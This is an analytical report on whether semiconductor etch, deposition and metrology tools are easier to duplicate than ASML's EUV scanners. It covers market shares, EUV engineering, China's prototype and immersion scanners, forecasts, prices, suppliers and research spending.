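# Are etch, deposition and metrology tools easier to duplicate than EUV scanners?

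## What are these machines, and what counts as duplicating one?

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes chips by building up thin patterned layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, deposition machines add material, scanners print a pattern, etch machines remove the material the pattern leaves exposed, and inspection and metrology machines check the result. The most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them. A wider group of American, Japanese, European, Korean and Chinese firms makes the etch and deposition machines ("process tools" here) and the inspection and metrology machines ("process control tools").

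Whether process tools and process control tools are easier to duplicate than EUV scanners depends on the tool and on what "duplicate" means. The number of firms that make them suggests that they are easier, but is not enough to show it. The answer matters for judging whether a country without access to foreign tools could build its own, and which machine would run short first if AI caused demand for computing to surge.

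### One layer, step by step

For example, a deposition tool might cover the wafer with an insulating film that will hold trenches for wiring. A coater/developer then spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, on top. The scanner shines light through a reticle, a plate that carries the pattern, and its optics shrink the image onto the resist. In positive resist, the more common type, the light makes the exposed areas easier to dissolve (Li, 2023, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*). The coater/developer then bakes the wafer and washes away the exposed resist, and the remaining resist forms a stencil.

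The film underneath is still intact. The etcher now cuts trenches in it through the openings in the stencil. Stripping and cleaning tools remove the leftover resist and residue, metrology tools measure the trenches and their alignment with the layer below, and inspection tools look for particles and broken lines. Fabs also measure before the etch, because they can wash off a misprinted resist and print again, but they cannot put back film the etcher has removed. Another deposition tool fills the trenches with metal, a polishing machine flattens the surface, and the next layer begins.

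A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, all aligned with nanometre precision. According to ASML's *How microchips are made*, EUV scanners print only the most critical layers, those with the smallest features, while older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners print the rest. Both kinds of layer also require deposition, etching and cleaning.

### What each machine does

A scanner prints very fine features and places them exactly over the features already on the wafer. DUV scanners focus the light with lenses, while EUV scanners have to use mirrors and get their light from tin droplets that a laser turns into plasma. One EUV scanner costs more than $250 million, according to the equipment analyst Castellano in *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions*.

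An etcher removes material from a wafer. In the usual dry type, radio-frequency power turns a gas in a vacuum chamber into a plasma. Reactive particles from the plasma combine with the film being etched, ions strike the wafer from above and drive the reaction downwards, and a pump removes the products. A recipe is the set of gases, pressure, power, temperature and time settings that produces a required result. Lam Research's *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual filing of a large American toolmaker, separates the etching of conductors, insulators and deep silicon, and lists different machines for each. The hard cases include the extremely deep, narrow holes in memory chips, where the etcher has to keep the width constant from top to bottom without etching neighbouring materials.

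Deposition tools add material in several different ways. In chemical vapour deposition (CVD), gases react at the wafer and leave a solid film. Physical vapour deposition (PVD) knocks atoms off a solid target, usually a metal, so that they land on the wafer. Atomic layer deposition (ALD) feeds in reactive gases one at a time, and each step adds at most about one layer of atoms before the reaction stops by itself. ALD is slow, but it coats the walls of deep, narrow structures evenly. Electroplating deposits copper wiring from a liquid.

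Process control tools check wafers without changing the pattern on them. A metrology tool measures a dimension, a film thickness or an alignment error, and an inspection tool finds defects. Engineers use the results to correct the other machines, so a bad process control tool does its damage indirectly, by letting a fault in an etcher or scanner affect many wafers. KLA's *Annual report* (2026) presents the American company's inspection, metrology and data analysis products as a way for chipmakers to reach their target yield, the share of chips that work, from early research to volume production.

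A fab can make up for a coarser scanner with extra deposition and etching, but this takes more machines. In multi-patterning, a fab prints one fine layer through several coarser exposures, or deposits thin spacers along the sides of printed lines and uses the spacers as the new pattern. With spacers, the thickness of the deposited film helps to set the width of the finished line. Castellano estimates that a fab processing 50,000 wafers a month at the 7-nanometre generation without EUV would need 20 DUV scanners, 350 etchers and 175 CVD tools, or about 26 etch and CVD machines for every scanner. These are one analyst's round numbers, but the proportion matters for any argument about shortages, because such a fab would need hundreds of process tools.

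### Who makes them

Chipmakers bought $135.1 billion of equipment in 2025, according to SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* reports a similar total of $136.2 billion, about a fifth of which was ASML's revenue of $27.5 billion. The next largest suppliers were Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and KLA. Wafer fab equipment, which excludes testing and packaging machines, accounted for $116.9 billion in 2025, and in July SEMI forecast $143.9 billion for 2026.

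SEMI's forecast that sales of all equipment would reach $165.9 billion in 2026 may already be too low. Third-quarter sales were a record $48.84 billion, 45% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). Sales for the first three quarters total about $126 billion, and a fourth quarter equal to the third would bring the year to about $175 billion.

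Market shares by type of machine are harder to establish because analysts define the categories differently. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University publishes shares by country for 2024. Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026), which Tokyo Electron commissioned, gives figures for that company. 24/7 Wall St.'s *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (2026) puts KLA's share of process control at 73.8%. An analysis by the Henry Fund (2026) at the University of Iowa puts it at about 60%, probably because the two sources define process control differently.

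| Category | Main suppliers | Share of world sales | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | ASML | 100% (2025) | TechInsights |
| All lithography scanners | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% (2024) | CSET |
| Coater/developers | Tokyo Electron | 91% (2025) | Envalith |
| Dry etch | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Hitachi | US firms 59%, Japanese firms 29% (2024) | Lam Research, CSET |
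| CVD | Applied Materials, Lam Research | US firms 78% (2024) | CSET |
| PVD | US firms, then NAURA of China | US firms 86%, NAURA 10% (2024) | CSET |
| ALD | ASM International, Lam Research, Wonik IPS | Chinese firms under 1% (2024) | Lam Research, CSET |
| Polishing | Applied Materials, Hwatsing | US firms 60% (2024) | CSET |
| Wet cleaning | Screen, Tokyo Electron, Semes, Lam Research | no figure | Lam Research |
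| Inspection and metrology | KLA, Applied Materials | KLA 60–74%, Applied Materials about 10% (2025) | Henry Fund, 24/7 Wall St. |

"Non-lithography" tools vary in how concentrated their suppliers are. Dry etch and wet cleaning each have four established vendors, but one firm has a 91% share of coater/developers, the machines that coat wafers for the scanner. That is a larger share than the Netherlands has of lithography as a whole, so the scanner is not the only concentrated step.

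A chipmaker that can generally choose from four etch vendors may have only one for the step it needs. Tokyo Electron had 23% of the dry etch market in 2025, but 100% of the market for the isotropic etch (one that removes material equally in all directions) used in gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate wraps around the channel that carries the current. In 2026, chipmakers were moving volume production to the 2-nanometre generation, which uses these transistors.

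Market concentration does not prove that a machine is hard to copy. CSET describes polishing tools as less complex than other fabrication tools, yet American firms sell 60% of them.

### Three senses of duplication

Much of the disagreement about these machines arises because people use "duplicate" to mean different things. In this report the word has three senses, and a machine can be easy to duplicate in one sense and hard in another.

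Expansion means that an existing maker builds more copies of its own tool. Coater/developers seem easy to duplicate in this sense. Tokyo Electron expects its revenue from them to grow by more than 50% in the fiscal year to March 2027, and it has cut the time between order and delivery across its products from four or five months to three or four. Coater/developers don't seem easy for anyone else to make, given how little of the market other firms have.

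Entry means that another firm builds a tool that does the same job well enough to replace the original. For example, Hwatsing, which came out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing, raised China's share of world sales of polishing tools from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023. But if the American suppliers stopped shipping, Hwatsing would have to multiply its output several times over to fill the gap, so expansion can still be a serious problem after a successful entry.

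Independent supply is entry without parts, service or software from the established supplier countries. Sales figures can be a poor measure of it. According to CSET, China tied with Japan in 2024 as the largest supplier of dry stripping tools, with 35% of the market. The leading vendor in China's share is Mattson Technology, a US-based firm that the Chinese state-backed investor Beijing E-Town bought in 2016. The purchase gave China a large market share but is little evidence that China could make the tools alone. Established vendors might not be independent in this sense either, since Lam Research reports that it can obtain certain components from only one supplier.

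### Two rival claims

Those who think process tools are easier to duplicate point first to the number of vendors. If four firms each sell dry etchers, the necessary knowledge exists in at least four places, and a fifth firm can hire engineers from any of them. Vendors also buy many of their parts from outside suppliers and build their machines from modules. A newcomer can therefore improve one chamber at a time, start with undemanding steps in older factories and use the income to move on to harder ones. Recent changes in market share fit this account. CSET found that between 2019 and 2024 Chinese firms gained eight percentage points of the world market in polishing, six in etch and cleaning, six in deposition and almost none in lithography.

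The opposing claim is that the machine is the smaller part of what a vendor sells. The chipmaker pays for a result on the wafer, such as a hole of a certain shape through a certain stack of films, repeated without drift for months. To deliver it, a vendor needs recipes and experience specific to that step, much of it gathered from tools already running in customers' fabs. Qualification, the testing by which a chipmaker approves a tool for a production step, adds to the incumbent's advantage. Lam Research says a chipmaker generally keeps the tool it has qualified for a given step and process generation, known as the tool of record, as long as it performs to specification. On this view, the several etch vendors do not really duplicate one another, since each has its own steps. One would also expect Tokyo Electron's hold on the isotropic etch and the near absence of Chinese firms from ALD, the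 most advanced kind of deposition.

Lam Research has a reason to tell investors that its position is secure, although the same filing warns that government support could strengthen domestic toolmakers in China. The more important problem is that process tools can be hard to duplicate and still be easier than EUV scanners. A newcomer may take ten years to match an etcher for the hardest memory holes, but nobody except ASML has brought an EUV scanner to market at all. To refute the comparison, those who stress process knowledge have to show that some process tools are nearly as hard to duplicate as EUV scanners.

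Four measures can help to decide between the claims, and each has a weakness.

The number of years to entry is the most direct measure, but it depends on the starting date. Hwatsing's research began in 2000, the company was founded in 2013, and its sales jumped in 2023, so entry into polishing tools took ten years from the company's founding or more than twenty from the start of research.

The performance gap is how far a newcomer's tool trails the best one on the same step. It has to be measured for a particular process generation, because a tool good enough at 28 nanometres may be useless at 3. Castellano judges that Chinese vendors can increasingly serve older and middle generations but do not yet compete across the leading edge, the most advanced processes in volume production.

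Market share is the easiest measure to find and probably the easiest to misread. CSET calls it a lagging indicator and warns against using it to judge what a company can build. Chinese vendors also gained sales because American-led export controls pushed foreign competitors out of part of the Chinese market, and a fab will buy a worse tool if it has no alternative.

Speed of expansion matters most when demand surges suddenly. Lead times and new factories give some idea of that speed. For example, Tokyo Electron plans to triple its capacity in Miyagi by 2027, according to Quartr's *Tokyo Electron (8035) Investor Day 2025 summary*. Sales figures are a rougher guide. The 45% rise in the third quarter of 2026 is in dollars, so it includes any price increases and any shift towards more expensive machines.

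## Why has no second firm built a production EUV scanner?

An EUV scanner combines several parts that each took many years to develop, and all of them have to reach full specification together before the machine is worth buying. The firms that make the hardest parts supply them only to ASML, so a rival would have to replace those suppliers as well. ASML took 13 years to get from its first prototypes to having chips made with its scanners in a product on sale. China has a prototype that makes EUV light, but as of late 2026 there are no reports of working chips from it.

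### From tin droplet to wafer

EUV scanners need mirrors because glass absorbs EUV light. Air absorbs it too, so the light has to travel through a vacuum.

According to ASML's *Light and lasers*, a generator shoots molten tin droplets about 25 microns wide into a chamber at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake, and a much stronger pulse turns the pancake into a plasma that emits EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second, so the laser has to hit 50,000 moving targets twice each. (Zeiss's *The light behind the digital age* gives 60,000 droplets a second.)

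Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, developed this source, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history that ASML published. The German firm Trumpf makes the laser. Trumpf says it amplifies a carbon dioxide laser pulse with a few watts of average power more than 10,000 times in five stages. heise's *EUV Lithography* puts the lasers at up to 40 kilowatts and the EUV output of ASML's current sources at 600 watts, so roughly 2% of the laser power becomes EUV light.

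A large curved mirror, the collector, gathers the light and focuses it into the rest of the machine. Flying tin would ruin the collector's surface, so a stream of gas turns stray tin into gaseous compounds and carries them off. The gas also absorbs some of the light, which limits how much gas engineers can use. In today's ASML sources the collector lasts well over a year, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, but tin contamination was one reason EUV was unfit for volume production for so long.

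Zeiss, also German, makes the mirrors that shape the light and project the pattern. Each one has up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, a few nanometres thick, and the layers have to be the right thickness for their reflections to reinforce one another. The surface has to be so smooth that if a mirror were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be 0.1 millimetres high, according to Zeiss. (ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* gives 1 millimetre, but this report uses Zeiss's figure because Zeiss makes the mirrors.) The mirrors also warm up in use, and a change of a few thousandths of a degree can distort the image enough to spoil chips, so small actuators keep correcting the mirrors' positions.

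One mirror takes months to make. The larger mirrors for ASML's newest "high-NA" scanners, which collect light over a wider range of angles to print finer features, take Zeiss about a year. Zeiss and ASML also had to develop new instruments to measure these mirrors, because existing ones weren't accurate enough. A newcomer would have to solve the same measurement problem before it could polish mirrors to the required tolerance.

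The light then reaches the reticle, which is a patterned mirror. The scanner exposes only a narrow slit of the pattern at a time, so the reticle and wafer move in opposite directions during the exposure. The reticle has to move farther and faster because its pattern is larger than the printed one. ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics* gives accelerations of 15 g for the reticle and 5 g for the wafer, with the two synchronised to the nanometre. Magnetic fields hold up the wafer tables, and sensors check their position about 20,000 times a second to within 60 picometres, less than the width of a silicon atom. ASML designs the whole system and obtains some of the stages and sensors from the United States.

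ASML slides from 2019, which EUV Litho published, give a limit of 1.4 nanometres for the alignment error between two layers when the same scanner prints both, and 2.0 nanometres when different scanners print them. The scanner also had to print 13-nanometre features and process at least 125 wafers an hour.

### Why the difficulties multiply

The best mirror on record reflects 70.3% of the EUV light that hits it, and the theoretical limit is 74%, according to Van Gerven. The losses compound, so ten reflections at 70% each leave 2.8% of the light, while ten at 65% leave 1.3%. A rival whose mirrors were only slightly worse than Zeiss's would therefore need a source about twice as powerful to print the same number of wafers.

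Chipmakers will only buy an EUV scanner if it prints enough wafers per hour. EUV scanners managed ten an hour in 2014, but chipmakers needed at least 125 for the technology to pay, according to World of Photonics' *Hitting a golf ball on the moon*, an interview with Peter Kürz of Zeiss. ASML reached 125 with a 250-watt source. A scanner needs both a strong source to print enough wafers to cover its cost and good alignment to print them correctly.

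Improving one part of the scanner also makes other parts harder to engineer. ASML tested a 1,000-watt source in 2025, using twice as many tin droplets and three laser pulses for each. More droplets mean more tin to keep off the mirrors. The scanner also has to withstand the extra power for years and move the reticle faster to make use of it. Although ASML already has the rest of the scanner, it is allowing about five years, until 2030, to get the new source ready for volume production.

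Unlike a new etch or deposition vendor, a new maker of EUV scanners can't start with the easier layers, because DUV scanners already print those at a lower price. In an open market, a mediocre EUV scanner has no customers, although export controls might create some in China.

### From prototype to production at ASML

ASML started its EUV programme in 1997 and in 2001 assigned a small group to build a prototype. The first two prototypes went to research centres in Belgium and New York State in 2006, and the New York centre used its machine to make test chips in 2008. ASML shipped a pre-production scanner to Samsung in 2010 and the first production model in 2013. The first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019.

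ASML took 13 years to get from a prototype to a product, and six years to get there from the first machine it called a production system. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) dates ASML's first working prototype to 2001, which would make the 13 years 18, but Hofman's more detailed account dates the start of the project to that year, not a working prototype.

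Developing the light source took much of this time. ASML had expected the optics to be the main obstacle, but Zeiss solved that problem relatively early. The source then missed its power targets for years, and customers complained in public. Chipmakers also needed one or two process generations to develop suitable reticles, photoresists and design software, and to learn how to use the machine. In 2012, Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to help pay for ASML's research and bought stakes in the company. Nikon and Canon, which had dropped out of EUV development, had no comparable support.

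ASML also secured its suppliers. It owns Cymer and 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics, and its contracts bar core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. A second firm can't buy Zeiss mirrors and Trumpf lasers and assemble them, so entering the market largely means developing an independent supply of components.

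### China's EUV prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Former ASML engineers reverse-engineered the technology, and the Chinese electronics company Huawei helps coordinate the work. The machine produced EUV light but hadn't made a working chip. It fills almost a whole factory floor because the team failed to match the size of ASML's machine and built a much larger one to get more power.

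Trivium China's *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025) treats the same report only as news of a light source. But Reuters' sources said that a Chinese optics institute in Changchun had also managed to feed the light into the prototype's optical system, although the optics still needed a lot of refinement.

The prototype relies heavily on foreign parts. The team salvages components from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer. It also uses export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while a camera films each desk. This is a reasonable way to learn, but second-hand parts can't support a production line. The prototype also trails ASML's machines, largely because China can't get optics like Zeiss's.

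The public evidence from 2026 mostly concerns light sources. In October, Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month, a Shanghai start-up called Langdao Silex showed a light source that produces about 15 watts. The company says 90% of the components are Chinese and it needs another three to five years to commercialise the source. Li (2026) names power and long-term stability as the main problems in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*.

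ASML's current sources are 40 times as powerful as Langdao's 15-watt source. If throughput fell in proportion to power, a scanner that processes 125 wafers an hour with a 250-watt source would process seven or eight with 15 watts. This estimate assumes the scanner has Zeiss mirrors. Reuters gave no power figure for the Shenzhen machine, which may have a better source than Langdao's.

Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggests that China is using these announcements to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). Ahn adds that a Korean firm, Esol, could describe its own EUV source for inspection machines in equally grand terms. That is a good reason to discount press releases, but it applies less to the Shenzhen project, which the government tried to keep secret.

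### China's immersion scanners

China is much closer to making immersion scanners, the most advanced type of DUV machine, than EUV scanners. Immersion scanners put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer features with the same light. They can print 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure, and fabs can use them to make 7-nanometre chips with multi-patterning.

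In July 2026 the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna delivered its first five immersion scanners, and fabs then began testing them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Aishengna plans to make about 20 in 2027. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) cites a higher figure from the *Financial Times*, 12 machines from the Shanghai firm Yuliangsheng by the end of 2026. The two counts may overlap, because Aishengna has taken in staff from Yuliangsheng. ASML makes about 130 immersion scanners a year, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

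These machines are behind ASML's in quality too. The Tom's Hardware article *China's top chip execs admit fragmentation is undermining the country's ASML alternative* compares Yuliangsheng's scanner to a model ASML designed in 2008. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, is testing Yuliangsheng's scanner on simpler chips and still relies on ASML for production. The scanner also reportedly uses Zeiss lenses. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses may have come from the second-hand market.

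The deliveries still matter. Chinese chipmakers used to avoid domestic scanners because ASML's were better, so domestic scanner makers lacked the production data they needed to improve. Huawei now invests in the component suppliers and helps get the machines into fabs. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, calls this "a project management role" (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*).

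The investment bank UBS expects Chinese immersion scanners to reach high-volume production in two to five years (TrendForce, *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years*, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected machines capable of 7-nanometre production to reach large-scale use only in the mid-2030s. The first shipments, a handful of 28-nanometre machines in testing, don't contradict that forecast, although ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents them as an embarrassment for it, a month after it was made. The shipments do suggest that China is a little ahead of schedule, since Yuliangsheng had earlier aimed for mass production in 2027 at the soonest.

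### Other ways to print fine features

A few groups are trying to avoid ASML's design. None of them has a rival machine in volume production.

A firm could make the plasma with an electric discharge instead of a laser. Imec, a Belgian research centre and ASML customer, received a scanner with a discharge source in 2011. A Chinese group has since built a discharge source that TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* likens to Western technology of 15 years ago, with a twentieth of the power.

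Particle accelerators can also produce EUV light. The American company xLight is developing an accelerator that would replace the tin source in ASML's scanners, but customers would still depend on ASML for the rest of the machine. Researchers associated with Tsinghua University are working on a different accelerator design and have reportedly received money for a test site. Another American company, Substrate, wants to build a complete scanner that uses X-rays. The AI Futures Project considers all three projects early-stage and advises heavy scepticism.

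Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned template into the resist, so it needs no EUV light. Canon makes nanoimprint machines and delivered one to a research consortium in Texas in 2024. Contact between the template and the wafer makes defects and alignment hard to control.

### When might China succeed?

Forecasts for Chinese EUV range from 2028 to the 2040s, but much of the difference comes from what each one counts as success.

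| Source of the forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target (Reuters) | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project (Reuters) | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel (AI Futures Project) | Pre-commercial EUV scanners | 2030 |
| UBS (TrendForce) | EUV scanners | Unlikely within ten years |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale production of 5-nanometre chips | Late 2030s |

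Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, made this forecast in March 2026. It implies working machines by 2030, but not in quantity. The AI Futures Project objects that "pre-commercial" is vague, since it would describe ASML's machines at any time between 2006 and 2019. The two forecasts are compatible, because China could print a few chips in 2030 and still need most of another decade to produce them in volume, as ASML did.

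The AI Futures Project reaches its date in two ways. It first counts 23 years from the start of commercial EUV development in 1997 to TSMC's 5-nanometre production in 2020. Adding 23 years to a Chinese start in 2015 or 2021 gives 2038 or 2044. It also compares the Shenzhen prototype with ASML's machines of 2006 to 2008, which came 12 to 14 years before 5-nanometre production. Adding that gap to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039.

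Both methods rely only on ASML's history, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ASML also had to find out what worked. For example, it tried xenon in its light source before switching to tin, a step China can skip. "No doubt this is technically feasible, it's just a question of timeline," Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters. China can also hire people who have built these machines, spend state money without waiting for a profit, and use AI to write software and run simulations. The AI Futures Project treats the effect of AI as a large uncertainty, and AI could bring the date forward by years.

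However, ASML began with suppliers that already led the world in optics and lasers, while China has to develop its suppliers at the same time as the scanner. The late 2030s therefore seem a reasonable central estimate for volume production, with a wide margin either way. Chinese fabs may also struggle to test an EUV scanner on realistic 5-nanometre wafers, because export controls restrict the advanced etch, deposition and metrology tools needed to make those wafers.

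## How do parts, suppliers and research spending compare?

An EUV scanner is much more expensive than an etch, deposition or inspection tool, and ASML spends more on research than any other toolmaker. Both facts suggest that scanners are harder to duplicate, but they are rough guides. Whether a newcomer can buy the parts matters more. The firms that make ASML's most difficult parts won't supply a rival, while makers of etch and deposition tools buy many of their parts on an open market. A few firms dominate that market, so the many makers of these tools often depend on the same suppliers.

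### Price, size and number of parts

ASML sold 48 EUV scanners in 2025, four of them high-NA models, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* gives EUV system sales of €11.6 billion, or about €240 million per scanner.

Other published prices differ from the €240 million average. heise online's *Lithography systems* gives €170–200 million for a standard scanner and about €350 million for a high-NA one. But if the four high-NA machines cost €350 million each, the other 44 averaged about €230 million, so the €170–200 million range probably applies to older models. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel gives $300–400 million, but the top of that range is a price for 2028. The €240 million average is probably a little low, because ASML booked some of its EUV revenue as upgrades to installed machines.

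The number of parts is less certain. Penn repeats the popular figure of about 100,000 in *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country*, but ASML (2025) says only that each system has "thousands of parts". In Electro Optics' *Extreme UV lithography creates smaller, faster and more powerful chips*, an ASML spokesperson gives figures of 44,000 parts and 12 tons, apparently for the optics of a high-NA scanner alone. All three figures could be right, since people may count a pump as one part or count every screw inside it.

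A high-NA scanner weighs more than 150 tonnes. Shipping one to Oregon took over 250 crates in 43 freight containers, Converge Digest reports. Assembling one takes 250 engineers six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's High-NA chipmaking tool will cost $380 million*.

Figures for etch and deposition tools are much harder to find because their makers report sales by region or type of customer, but generally not prices, part counts or machines shipped. Most are cluster tools, in which several process chambers share one robot that moves wafers in a vacuum. A cluster tool costs roughly from a few million dollars to a little over ten million, depending on the process and the number of chambers.

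ASML also sells metrology and inspection machines, so its accounts allow an estimate of their price. ASML's *Strategic report* lists 535 systems sold in 2025, of which 327 were lithography machines and 208 were metrology and inspection machines. Those 208 brought in €825 million, or about €4 million each, so an average EUV scanner cost as much as 60 of them. KLA's best optical inspection machines cost far more than €4 million, probably tens of millions of dollars, but KLA doesn't publish a price list.

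| | EUV scanner | Etch or deposition cluster tool | High-end inspection tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | About €240 million on average (2025) | Roughly $3–10 million or more | Probably tens of millions of dollars |
| Parts | Tens of thousands, often put at 100,000 | No reliable figure | No reliable figure |
| Weight | Over 150 tonnes (high-NA) | No reliable figure | No reliable figure |
| Suppliers | About 800 for all ASML products (about 2022) | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
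| Units sold a year | 48 (2025) | No published count, probably thousands across all makers | No published count |

A high price is weak evidence that a machine is hard to copy, because the price also depends on how much the machine is worth to customers and whether they have an alternative. In 2025, building ASML's systems cost less than half of what customers paid for them.

Part counts indicate how much a maker has to buy, assemble and test, but not how hard each part is to duplicate. One mirror that nobody else can polish is a bigger obstacle than 10,000 cables and bolts. An etcher with a tenth as many parts as a scanner could still be very hard to match if the difficulty is in controlling the plasma. Part counts and weight are more useful for judging how hard it is to expand production, because a company that wants to double its output needs twice as many of every part, and more floor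 space and trained staff to assemble them.

### What "5,100 suppliers" means

ASML buys about 80% of its materials and components by value from outside and has 5,100 suppliers. Most of these suppliers don't make anything that goes into a scanner, though commentators often cite the 5,100 figure to show how hard a scanner would be to copy.

ASML had roughly 5,000 suppliers in about 2022, according to Electro Optics. About 4,200 provided general goods and services, including temporary staff, logistics and cafeterias. Only about 800 supplied materials, parts or equipment for building the machines, and some 250 of those received 92% of what ASML spent on the 800. ASML called these 250 "critical", meaning they supplied a unique or single-source part, would take more than 12 weeks to replace, or made parts with long production times.

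The count of 800 suppliers also covers ASML's DUV scanners and inspection machines, so an EUV scanner alone needs fewer. Patel puts the number at more than 10,000, but that seems to include the suppliers' own suppliers. A rival would have to replace at most a few hundred direct suppliers, and most of the difficulty would come from a handful of them.

Zeiss is ASML's most important supplier. ASML says that Zeiss's production capacity limits how many lithography systems ASML can make. If Zeiss stopped producing optics for long, ASML says it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business. ASML also says that EUV parts are often too specialised for a second source to make economic sense. A newcomer would therefore have trouble finding a supplier with spare capacity, even if ASML had no exclusive contracts.

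Counting the parts that a newcomer can't buy at any price would be a more useful way to judge how hard it is to enter each market. For an EUV scanner, these include the mirrors, the complete light source and the laser that drives it. An etch company designs its own chamber and often its own wafer chuck, but it can buy most of the other major hardware unless export controls prevent it.

### Research spending

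ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, more than any other toolmaker. But two Chinese companies, AMEC and NAURA, spend a larger share of their sales on it. AMEC, based in Shanghai, is best known for etchers. NAURA, based in Beijing, makes etch, deposition, cleaning and heat-treatment tools.

| Company | Financial year | Research spending | In US dollars | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
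| ASML | 2025 | €4.7 billion | $5.3 billion | 14.4% |
| Applied Materials | To October 2025 | $3.6 billion | $3.6 billion | 13% |
| Lam Research | To June 2025 | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion | 11% |
| Tokyo Electron | To March 2025 | ¥250 billion | $1.6 billion | 10% |
| KLA | To June 2025 | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion | 11% |
| NAURA | 2024 | 5.4 billion yuan | $0.75 billion | 18% |
| AMEC | 2024 | 2.5 billion yuan | $0.34 billion | 27% |

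The dollar conversions and the figures for companies other than ASML are approximate, and most of these companies have since reported results for a later year. The Chinese totals include some development costs that the companies record as assets instead of expenses, which makes their shares look higher compared with the American ones.

Research spending as a share of sales mostly reflects how large a company is relative to its ambitions. AMEC's share is more than twice Lam's, but its research budget is about a sixth of Lam's. AMEC and NAURA together spend about half as much as Lam, although the same money pays for more engineers in China because salaries are lower.

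The share also doesn't show how many products the money covers. ASML lists its main research projects for 2025 but doesn't publish a budget for each. The projects fall into about seven lines: standard EUV, high-NA EUV, immersion scanners, older types of DUV scanner, optical metrology, electron-beam inspection, and software. An even split would give each line about €670 million, or roughly $760 million. Lam sells a wider range of machines for etching, deposition and cleaning. If these make up 15 product lines, an even split of Lam's $2.1 billion in research spending would give each line $140 million.

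On these assumptions, ASML spends more than five times as much on research per product line as Lam, although its research spending as a share of sales is only about three percentage points higher. The gap is probably larger for EUV. If EUV took half of ASML's research budget, the two EUV product lines would receive nearly €1.2 billion each.

These numbers are only illustrative, because they depend on what counts as a product line. Lam's research spending would be $210 million per line if it had ten lines and $105 million if it had 20. Products also share research. ASML designed its high-NA scanner to have as much as possible in common with the standard one, and a toolmaker can use the same wafer-handling platform for several kinds of chamber. But ASML would still spend far more per line under any reasonable count.

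One year's budget also understates what a newcomer has to match. ASML spent €23 billion on research from 2019 to 2025, after the main problems with EUV had been solved. Zeiss, Trumpf and other suppliers also did their own research, some of which ASML paid for. But part of ASML's budget goes to improving machines that already work, so the €23 billion is not an estimate of what a rival would have to spend.

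### Who makes the subsystems

Toolmakers buy many of an etcher's main working parts, called subsystems. Mass-flow controllers meter the gases into the chamber. A radio-frequency power supply drives the plasma, and a matching network keeps the power from reflecting back. An electrostatic chuck holds the wafer flat with an electric field and controls its temperature. Vacuum valves seal the chamber and work with the pumps to regulate the pressure. Ceramic parts line the areas where plasma would otherwise eat away metal, which would shed particles onto the wafer. Deposition tools use many of the same subsystems.

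Only a few companies make each of these at the quality needed for advanced chips. Any market share in the table is the leading company's own approximate figure and depends on how that company defines its market.

| Subsystem | Main established makers | Leading share | Chinese makers include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-frequency power | MKS and Advanced Energy (US), Comet (Switzerland), Trumpf (Germany), Daihen (Japan) | No reliable figure | CSL, Injet |
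| Vacuum valves | VAT (Switzerland), followed by Japanese and American firms | VAT, about 75% | Kinglai |
| Dry vacuum pumps | Edwards (UK), Ebara and Kashiyama (Japan) | No reliable figure | SKY Technology, Hanbell |
| Mass-flow controllers | Horiba and Fujikin (Japan), MKS and Brooks Instrument (US) | Horiba, about 60% | Sevenstar |
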